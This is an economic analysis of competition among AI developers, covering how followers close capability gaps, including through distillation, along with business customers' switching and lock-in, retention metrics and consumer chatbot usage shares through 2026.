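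A serious competitor needs a great deal of money. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of a developer's computing budget goes to experiments rather than training the final model, so a poorer company can also try fewer ideas. France's Mistral, which has raised far less than the leaders, was 2.5 points behind the best model in July 2024 and 19 points behind in April 2026.

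If capital were the only barrier, though, other rich companies should have led at some point. The next table uses Epoch AI's September scores to show how far three late entrants were from the leader when they released each model.

| Developer | Model | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 7.3 |
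| xAI | Grok-2, December 2024 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version), August 2026 | 7.3 |

xAI is the best case for Evans. Musk announced it in July 2023, and two years later Grok 4 was practically level with the best model in the world. But it got there at great expense. Epoch's very rough estimates imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scored three points higher a month later. Meta fell from one point behind to almost twelve in nine months, and a shortage of money can't explain that. Amazon is rich too, and the Nova Pro model it released in December 2024 scored below the original GPT-4 from 21 months earlier.

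By August 2026 the newest models from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were within one point of each other. The frontier had first passed that level in February, so all three were about six months behind, though they had spent vastly different amounts. Enough money seems to get a company close behind the leaders, and sometimes briefly level with them. The remaining gap presumably reflects the leaders' skill and accumulated know-how, which are harder to buy. Newcomers have therefore been able to compete, contrary to the prediction that they would fail for lack of something they can't buy, but none has yet taken a lasting lead.

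Chinese developers also face US export controls on advanced chips, which funding doesn't remove. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

### Borrowed methods, hired staff and cheaper training

Rivals can start by reading what has been published about a frontier model. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some with much less computation. Epoch AI suggests that part of the reason is psychological, in that developers are willing to put serious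 effort into an approach once another developer has shown that it works.

Open-weight releases make copying even easier. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view among people in the field that other Chinese developers keep up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, which they then improve with further training.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Sernau complained in 2023. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in early 2025, released a model in July 2026 that scored about as well as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier. But hiring doesn't clearly favor followers, because the leaders hire from everyone else and pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

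Training methods also become more efficient, so reaching a given level of performance takes less computation over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would need about 27 months (3.3 halvings) to match the leader's current model through better algorithms alone. If it also tripled its computing every year, it would need about 13 months.

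The best open-weight models take only about half that time. So either their developers have less of a disadvantage than the tenfold figure suggests, or they get outside help. General copying probably doesn't help enough. Epoch AI points out that leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models, and that a follower who understands a new method the day it appears still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch considers distillation the most convincing explanation, because a strong model's outputs help weaker developers much more than they help the developer that already has the model.

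### How distillation works

The classic method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every possible word a raw score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a teacher model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a raw score of 6, Sydney 3 and Melbourne 1. At a temperature of 1, the rounded probabilities are 95, 5 and 1 percent. At a temperature of 3, they are 64, 24 and 12 percent.

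Raising the temperature brings out what the teacher knows about the wrong answers. An ordinary training example contains only the word "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, also reveal that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than Melbourne, and the student learns from all of this at once. Its training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = (1 − *λ*) × (−log *q*(correct word)) + *λ* × *T*² × (−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ)

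The first part is the usual penalty for giving the correct word a low probability *q*, at temperature 1. The second part penalizes departures from the teacher's probabilities, with teacher and student both at temperature *T*. The weight *λ* sets the balance between the two. Dividing the scores by *T* shrinks the second part's influence on training by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying by *T*² restores it.

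A company can easily do this with its own models, but a competitor usually can't, because an API normally returns words and not the full list of probabilities. Competitors can instead send the teacher many questions, collect its replies, and train the student to predict each reply word by word. Strictly speaking, this is ordinary training on synthetic data, though almost everyone calls it distillation.

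Training on sampled answers is closely related to training on soft targets. If the teacher answers the question about Australia's capital many times at a temperature of 1, about 95 percent of its answers will be Canberra and 5 percent Sydney, so the average penalty on the student is the same as with soft targets at that temperature. But sampling takes more data to teach the same thing, because each answer is only one draw from the distribution that a soft target contains in full.

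### What a student can learn

Early results from training on another model's answers were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models barely improved at tasks that the training data didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, although they still got facts wrong.

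Several of these researchers had built Koala, which Sernau cited in his memo as evidence that open source was catching up. The raters who liked Koala may have been responding mostly to its style. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

DeepSeek reported a very different result in January 2025, in the paper that introduced R1. It tried two ways of teaching reasoning to the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The other was distillation from R1, using about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions that DeepSeek had filtered for correctness.

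| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Distillation produced better results on every test and took far less computation. The distilled model also came fairly close to R1, which scored 79.8 percent on AIME.

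This doesn't really contradict the Berkeley study. The Berkeley student models were trained mostly on short finished answers, while DeepSeek's were trained on each step of the reasoning, mainly from correct solutions. Qwen2.5 was also a much stronger base model than anything open in early 2023, so the lesson about base models still holds. Epoch AI's comparison of student sizes supports it, with the AIME score falling from 72.6 percent at 32 billion parameters to 55.5 percent at 7 billion and 28.9 percent at 1.5 billion.

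Epoch estimates that distillation can cut the computation needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on a narrow one such as competition mathematics. But distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and learning to act over many steps, as an agent must, seems to require reinforcement learning on the follower's own computers. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is effective and takes little computation, but that going beyond the teacher model requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

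### The accusations

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek. It gave no figures. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee.

That month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

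These numbers represent quite different activities. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, and that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into another model. AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks MiniMax's amount could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, they would have produced only a little over 1 billion tokens. That might help with a particular skill, but can't explain much of DeepSeek's general ability.

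The amount of alleged copying also doesn't match the results. In Epoch AI's September scores, MiniMax's best model by June 2026 had 148 points, DeepSeek's had 149 and Moonshot's had 151. Z.ai, which was not one of the three companies Anthropic had named, had 152. MiniMax might have been further behind without Claude, and nobody knows how much copying Anthropic failed to detect. Still, the ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers keep up mainly by distilling American models.

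When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers responded to that year's accusation by telling the journal's reviewers that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing some AI-generated text. Their reply doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, and it attributed the accounts to the three companies itself. The closest thing to an independent test concerns the accusation that DeepSeek used OpenAI examples to train R1. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, said that other groups' attempts to reproduce the work suggested its method was good enough without such examples, but that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had used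 none.

### Would restricting access lengthen leads?

Developers already make distillation harder. They forbid customers in their terms of service to train competing models on the outputs, check customers' identities, and watch for unusual patterns of use. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. This withholds the kind of worked solutions that made DeepSeek's distilled models so good, but it also prevents honest customers from inspecting the reasoning.

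A developer can go further and keep its best model for itself or a few chosen customers. Epoch AI expects that this would make it hard for poorer developers to keep up through distillation. The follower described earlier triples its computing every year while its algorithms improve at the historical rate. If distillation had been saving it two-thirds of its computation, losing that help would set it back about six months. That would roughly double the present open-weight lag, but the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed saving.

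Restricting access to a model does much less to hold back the other leading developers, who have plenty of computing power and don't need a rival's outputs. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely the same month. Given how long training takes, OpenAI almost certainly didn't build GPT-5.5 by copying Mythos. Yet in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78 on PortBench to Mythos Preview's 80, and led 71 to 66 on a set of hacking challenges. Mythos Preview had a clear lead of 57 to 41 at building working attacks from known software flaws, and a smaller lead of 90 to 81 at fixing reported bugs in public software projects.

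A developer can extend its capability lead without extending its commercial lead. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival matches it in November. The developer has been ahead for ten months, but its customers have had a better product for only four. The developer benefits from the other six months only if it can use the model internally, for example to speed up its research.

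## Do business customers leave when a rival's model becomes better?

Few business customers seem to cancel when a rival's model becomes better, but their supplier can still lose a lot of business. A company that uses Claude, for example, might start paying for OpenAI's model as well, or keep its existing work on Claude and give new projects to OpenAI.

Researchers use three measures of how business customers respond when a rival's model becomes better, and the results often differ. Some count the tokens a model reads and writes. Others count the businesses that pay a supplier anything, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $20 million. The third measure is spending, which matters most for estimating the cost of holding back, but spending data is the hardest to get.

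### Three releases in early 2025

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked at what happened to existing models when a strong new one appeared. His data covered 11 January to 11 April 2025 and came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one API. During those three months, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first model to lead a range of benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it promoted mainly for coding.

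Customers adopted all three models quickly, and usage leveled off within a few weeks of the initial jump. But only Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly drew customers' usage away from another model, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of DeepSeek's models hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, but usage of those models didn't visibly decline.

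Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4 percent without extended reasoning, and it cost $1.25 per million tokens compared with Claude's $3. Claude's usage still didn't clearly fall. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmarks didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with popular coding tools. A simpler explanation is that the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter was free but limited how much each developer could use it, so customers couldn't have moved all their work to it.

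Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used a longer run of data and found that usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened as usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. In a growing market, flat usage means a falling share. Total usage of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. With that much growth, a model that started with 40 percent of the market and kept the same daily usage would end with about 8 percent.

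Spending also grew more slowly than token use. While tokens rose fivefold, Fradkin's estimate of daily revenue on OpenRouter rose only from about $85,000 to $200,000. Revenue per million tokens therefore fell from $1.70 to $0.80. He applied April's prices to the whole period, so price cuts can't explain the fall. Presumably customers did more of their new work on cheap or free models.

Fradkin also found that popular apps sent work to several developers' models. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. But each user of an app might have stuck to one model, so we need data on individual customers to find out whether they multi-home.

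### A year of changing leaders

Demirer and colleagues extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and added records of individual firms' usage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft.

On OpenRouter, the leading company changed several times in 2025. Anthropic reached about 50 percent of tokens early in the year, and Google later passed 40 percent. In late August, xAI took a large share from both. By December, the ten most popular models had about 60 percent of usage. The same ten had about 30 percent in September, and none of them had existed in February.

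Part of the turnover between models comes from customers upgrading to their supplier's next model, so customers look less loyal than they are. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, and Anthropic lost no business through these upgrades.

xAI's rise is also less impressive in money than in tokens. Its Grok Code Fast 1 model won a huge share of usage within a week of its launch in August 2025, helped by subsidized prices and deals with coding apps. On Roo Code it was free. Usage of Claude Sonnet 4, which was perhaps the leading coding model at the time, carried on growing as before. So xAI took first place in tokens largely by attracting work that nobody had been paying Anthropic to do.

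Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. The best model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but nine-tenths of tokens went to models at about 0.6 or below. The usage-weighted average was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. When a developer falls behind the frontier, its programming customers are more likely to notice than its translation customers, who have little reason to leave.

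### The discount that most customers turn down

If customers treated models as interchangeable, they would quickly switch to open-weight ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same intelligence score.

The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Open-weight models' share of spending must have been much smaller. If they cost a tenth as much per token as closed models and process 25 percent of tokens, they account for about 3 percent of spending.

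Customers may turn down the discount because the models aren't equally good. The private tests in which GLM-5.2 did much worse than its public scores suggested would support that explanation. Customers may also care about privacy, support or a familiar name. A leading developer loses its advantage in quality when open-weight models catch up, but its reputation for reliability may last longer.

Even customers who have already chosen an open-weight model don't always look for the cheapest supplier. Several companies often host the same model, so their products are about as close to identical as a real market gets. In Bertrand's model, where products are identical, the host with the lowest price would take the whole market. Demirer and colleagues found that when one host's price was 10 percent lower, it processed only about 11 percent more tokens. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and this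 is a short-run estimate, while customers may take time to react. It still suggests that a small price advantage moves much less business than it would in Bertrand's model.

### Staying with a model or with a supplier

The Azure data, which follow individual firms, show that about a quarter of firms used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and nearly half did by mid-2025. But most firms that used more than one sent over 90 percent of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

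The finding that firms on Azure concentrate on a single model is not evidence that they are loyal to their AI supplier. Nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm could use several models and still have only one supplier. The Azure data also exclude spending on other platforms. A firm that used only GPT-4o on Azure might have been spending twice as much on Claude through Amazon. The later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis), published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026, uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover and prices but omits the one about firms concentrating on a single model.

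Data on Azure customers are more informative about upgrades. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular existing models immediately fell steeply. These customers probably included many established companies, which would have had to check that their software still worked with the new model. Their quick move suggests that checking wasn't a serious obstacle, at least when the new model came from the same supplier and through the same account.

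Other customers keep old models for a long time. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, their company's service, in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still received 32 percent of requests in the published sample, compared with about 25 percent for the newer V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also remained popular after its successors came out.

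Li and colleagues suggest that customers keep a model they have already tested and adjusted their prompts for, but warn that their data are a snapshot and can't show how quickly customers switched models. A customer who keeps an old open-weight model can still switch hosts. In the sample, 23 of the 29 hosts offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Li and colleagues calculate that choosing among hosts could have cut the cost of running one Qwen model by 38 percent.

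### What companies pay for

Ramp, which issues corporate cards and manages expenses, tracks payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. In January 2026, 35.9 percent of them paid OpenAI and 19.5 percent paid Anthropic, whose share was rising fast. *Anthropic's breakout month*, published by Ramp, concluded that OpenAI's customers weren't leaving for Anthropic. About 4 percent of each company's customers canceled per month, and 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's new customers were adding it as a second supplier.

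The January figures imply that about 41 percent of businesses paying either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both. By May this had risen to 52 percent, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Ramp had thought these businesses might be comparing the two and would eventually pick one, which would have reduced the overlap. The same newsletter reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had "switched from another GenAI vendor", which seems to conflict with the earlier finding. Some of these customers may have left smaller suppliers, or moved most of their work to Anthropic while still paying OpenAI.

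Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4 percent of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relays Ramp's data, put Anthropic at 44.8 percent in October 2026, up from 16.6 percent a year earlier, and OpenAI at 40.6 percent, unchanged from a year earlier. Ramp has evidently revised its series, because its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* originally put OpenAI's share in October 2025 at 35.8 percent. Despite the revision, the direction is clear, with Anthropic's customer base nearly tripling over the year and OpenAI's showing no net loss.

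That doesn't mean OpenAI kept the same customers. If every customer has a 4 percent chance of canceling each month, 39 percent will have canceled within a year. OpenAI had to find many new or returning customers to keep its total from falling.

Businesses also didn't simply follow the best test scores. OpenAI usually led Epoch AI's index through mid-2026, but Anthropic gained far more business customers. Anthropic's models may have been better at coding than a general index can measure, and Claude Code is itself a popular product. Businesses also tolerated frequent outages at Anthropic. In spring 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* described the outages as a threat to the company's growth, but Anthropic's share kept rising through the summer.

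The number of customers is a poor guide to revenue, though, because most customers spend very little. In Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), the top 1 percent of AI adopters spend more than $7,400 per employee per month, and the median adopter spends $11.95. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of all spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing the work of a few hundred of those firms would therefore reduce revenue far more than thousands of canceled subscriptions.

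These big spenders have been cutting costs without changing supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early autumn. At the lower price, a firm would need to use 69 percent more tokens to spend the same amount. Price cuts explain part of the fall, but some companies have also made a cheaper model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra or Anthropic's Sonnet, the default for their staff. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent.

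In September, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly to 43.8 percent, while token spending on it through Ramp fell 13 percent, according to Freedom Bunker. Total AI spending recovered to a new peak in October, but it was only 1.65 percent higher than in September, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

Few customers appear to be leaving for open-weight models. Ramp detects the use of these models through routing platforms, which also sell closed models, and only 6.4 percent of Ramp's customers that buy AI pay for such platforms. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models had no visible effect on the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

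Each of these sources covers a different part of the market:

| Data | What they measure | What they mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens per model | Firms that buy directly from developers, ChatGPT, some large apps such as Cursor |
| Azure, to June 2025 | Tokens per firm and model | Anthropic's and Google's models |
| AI Ping | Requests per model | Closed models |
| Ramp | Paying firms and spending | Firms that don't use Ramp, AI included in the price of other software |

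OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch, because the service is designed to make switching easy and mostly attracts startups and app developers. It is also a small part of the market. Customers spent $200,000 a day on it in April 2025, or $73 million a year, while businesses were spending $8.4 billion on model APIs by mid-2025, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Demirer and colleagues cite. Azure's data have the opposite bias, because its customers had few models from other suppliers to switch to. Ramp's customers are the closest to ordinary businesses, but they are all in the United States.

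### What could make leaving expensive

Business customers can switch providers fairly freely today, but this might not last. In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that Bertrand-style price competition will wipe out the profit from selling access to models. They expect developers to respond by selling products that become part of how a customer works, as makers of business software did. Customers would then find it much harder to leave.

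The most basic obstacle to switching is testing. A company that builds an agent on Claude writes detailed instructions for it and checks its work on hundreds of real cases. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company has to repeat those checks.

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on one model, a rival can do the same work for 20 percent less, and switching would cost $40,000 in staff time. Switching would save $10,000 a month and recover its cost in four months. But leads have typically lasted only about three months. If the company's current supplier is likely to match the rival's offer that quickly, the company does better to wait. Short leads therefore give customers a reason to stay, and a developer that is briefly behind may lose fewer of them than one would expect from its test scores.

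This protection is weaker with the biggest customers. A company that spends $1 million a month would save $200,000 a month by moving. Even if moving cost five times what it would cost the smaller company, it would recover the money in one month. The biggest customers can also best afford to keep a second supplier tested and ready.

Stored context could give customers a stronger reason to stay. An AI product accumulates a customer's documents, past conversations, custom skills and working procedures, which a rival's product would lack. Narayanan and Kapur are most concerned about AI "digital workers", and describe Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major developer. If a digital worker works with every team in a company, it picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. They write that it "effectively cannot be fired" unless the company can take that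 knowledge elsewhere.

Much of the data that would make an assistant hard to replace is currently stored in systems run by other companies, such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. AI developers would need access to that data, and those companies have their own AI products to sell.

Security reviews mainly protect a customer's existing AI suppliers from newcomers. Before a bank sends client records to a new AI company, its lawyers and security staff have to review the company, which could take longer than testing the model. The reviews do much less to stop customers from moving between OpenAI and Anthropic, because about half of the businesses that pay either one already pay both.

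A business that buys AI models through a cloud company can switch developers without signing a new contract. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so a company can use Claude under a cloud contract it already has. If it has committed to spend a certain amount with Amazon, it may be able to count Claude toward the total, but that commitment ties it only to Amazon. Azure customers had a good reason to stay with OpenAI when Azure didn't offer Claude. Microsoft added Anthropic's models in late 2025, which let those customers switch developers without leaving Azure.

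AI developers can also ask customers directly for commitments, through multi-year contracts, prepaid credits or discounts for a promised level of spending. Buyers seem to have more bargaining power. Businesses tell Ramp that these contracts rarely assume higher spending than normal, and that developers offer discounts to get them signed. Narayanan and Kapur add that experienced purchasing departments will insist on being able to leave, and that competition authorities can easily spot restrictive contracts.

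Bundling is more powerful, but it helps Microsoft and Google rather than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no office suite to put their models in. Microsoft includes Copilot in its office software and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so a customer may feel that the AI costs nothing extra. Ramp's figures may understate the effect of bundling. Only 4.5 percent of businesses paid Google for AI in January 2026, but a firm that uses Gemini through its Workspace subscription probably wouldn't be counted.

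Habit, attachment and trust can also keep customers from switching, even without a technical barrier. Employees learn how to get good results from one product and may lose the skill of working without it. Some users grow attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users complained about losing it. Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of advice or writing even after paying for it, so they may rely on a name they trust, much as they do when choosing a lawyer.

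### Why leaving may stay cheap

The best reply to this account is that customers can anticipate lock-in, and other companies make money by helping them avoid it. Services like OpenRouter let a programmer switch models by changing little more than a name in the code. OpenRouter charges 5.5 percent on the credits its customers buy, a modest price for the ability to switch. Narayanan and Kapur accept that such tools have removed most of the work of switching APIs.

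Open standards could also make it easier for companies to change the model behind their agents. An agent needs software that connects the model to a company's files and programs and decides which step comes next. If an AI developer owns that software, switching models means rebuilding the connections, which a company can avoid if the software follows a common standard. Narayanan and Kapur concede that the profits would then go to the customers and the firms that set up their agents, instead of to the AI developers.

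However, compatibility is often worse than advertised. Li and colleagues point out that an API can officially support a common format and still return the wrong error codes, reject certain settings or cut off long inputs. An application may work well until it runs into one of these problems. Routing tools make it easy to try a different model, but businesses still need to test whether they can trust it with the job.

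Routing platforms make a difference only if customers use them, and few of Ramp's businesses pay for one. They may not need to, since a firm that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic directly can shift work between them itself. Threatening to leave may also be enough to get a better price. But if a company stores years of its work only in one supplier's assistant, its other subscriptions may no longer be much of an alternative.

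Most of the strong forms of lock-in are still plans, and AI companies' attempts to build platforms have had little success. Narayanan and Kapur judge that OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT failed and that Claude's plugins do little to hold customers. If a developer waits three months to release a model in 2026, its customers can therefore easily give their next project to a rival, but they have little reason to replace what already works. The same delay would hurt the developer more if rivals used it to install digital workers that customers could never replace.

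### What Anthropic's retention figure leaves open

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent looks like the strongest evidence for lock-in. It means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, whereas in ordinary business software even a 30 percent increase would be very good. But because the measure combines all of those customers, including any who left, very large increases from some can hide the loss of others.

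Net revenue retention can be high even when most customers have left. In a hypothetical example, Anthropic had 100 customers last year, and each spent $1 million. This year 60 of them have left, 39 spend $10 million each, and one spends $510 million. Total revenue from these customers has risen from $100 million to $900 million, so net revenue retention is 900 percent. Gross revenue retention, a stricter measure that ignores any increase in a customer's spending, is only 40 percent.

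The single huge customer in the example is fairly realistic. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites Reuters' account of the prospectus, according to which two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Freedom Bunker guesses that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1 percent of Anthropic's customers produced 46 percent of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25 percent a year earlier. With spending this uneven, a retention figure mostly describes a small number of companies. If the guess about coding tools is right, the biggest of these companies are also well placed to send work elsewhere, since such tools can offer their users several developers' models.

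Retention can also soar while a supplier loses ground with every customer it has. For a single customer,

net revenue retention = growth in the customer's total AI spending × (supplier's share now / supplier's share a year ago)

Suppose a bank spent $1 million on AI last year, all of it with Anthropic. This year it spends $30 million, $9 million with Anthropic and $21 million with OpenAI. The bank's total spending has grown 30-fold and Anthropic's share has fallen from 100 to 30 percent, so Anthropic's retention is 30 × 0.3, or 900 percent. Anthropic would report this very high retention even though the bank now does most of its business with a competitor.

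There is no evidence that Anthropic's customers have left when a rival's model became better. Its growth in Ramp's data suggests that it has been gaining share. But customers who are free to leave will also spend more with a supplier they currently prefer, so we would expect high retention with or without lock-in. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to Freedom Bunker. Many of these customers can cut their spending from one month to the next without canceling anything.

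A better test would track the same customers' spending with every supplier after a rival releases a clearly better model. If Anthropic's share held up for a year, that would be good evidence of lock-in. Net revenue retention alone would be slow to show a loss of share, because total spending is growing so quickly. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that business spending on model APIs grew 2.4-fold in the first half of 2025, or almost sixfold at an annual rate. If each customer's spending grew that fast, a supplier that lost half its share of it would still have net revenue retention of nearly 300 percent.

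## Has ChatGPT's head start with consumers lasted?

If going first brings a lasting advantage anywhere in AI, it should be among consumers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google didn't open its rival Bard, later renamed Gemini, to the public until March 2023, and by then ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Meta had put a similar chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for Americans in August 2022, so ChatGPT is an early leader in Golder and Tellis's terms rather than the first of its kind. Almost half of the early leaders they studied later lost first place.

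### Weekly users and monthly users

OpenAI reports weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google and Meta report monthly users for their assistants. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures since 2023. Gemini's figures for 2025 come from Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025), and its August 2026 figure from TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026). Most of Meta's figures come from Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026).

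| | ChatGPT, weekly | Gemini, monthly | Meta AI, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – | – |
| August–September 2024 | 200 million | – | 384 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million | 350 million | – |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 450 million | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million | over 1 billion |
| February–March 2026 | over 900 million | – | 1.2 billion |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | 1 billion | – |
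| October 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | – |

Google's monthly total includes people who open Gemini only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss, so ChatGPT is further ahead of Gemini than the table suggests. Comparing monthly users is fairer. ChatGPT's mobile app alone reached a billion in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), while Gemini had 950 million in July. Meta AI more than tripled its users in 18 months because Meta put it inside Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people came across it without looking for it.

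ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen built their audiences in mainland China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so they didn't have to overcome its head start. DeepSeek competes with ChatGPT worldwide but has only about 4 percent of use.

### A smaller share of a bigger market

Estimates of ChatGPT's share of use differ greatly, even when they rely on data from the same company, Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites and apps. El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimates of browser visits for September 2026. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, gives the shares for July to September after the marketing agency Graphite added Similarweb's estimates for mobile apps.

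| Assistant | Browser visits only | Browser and mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25% | 5% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
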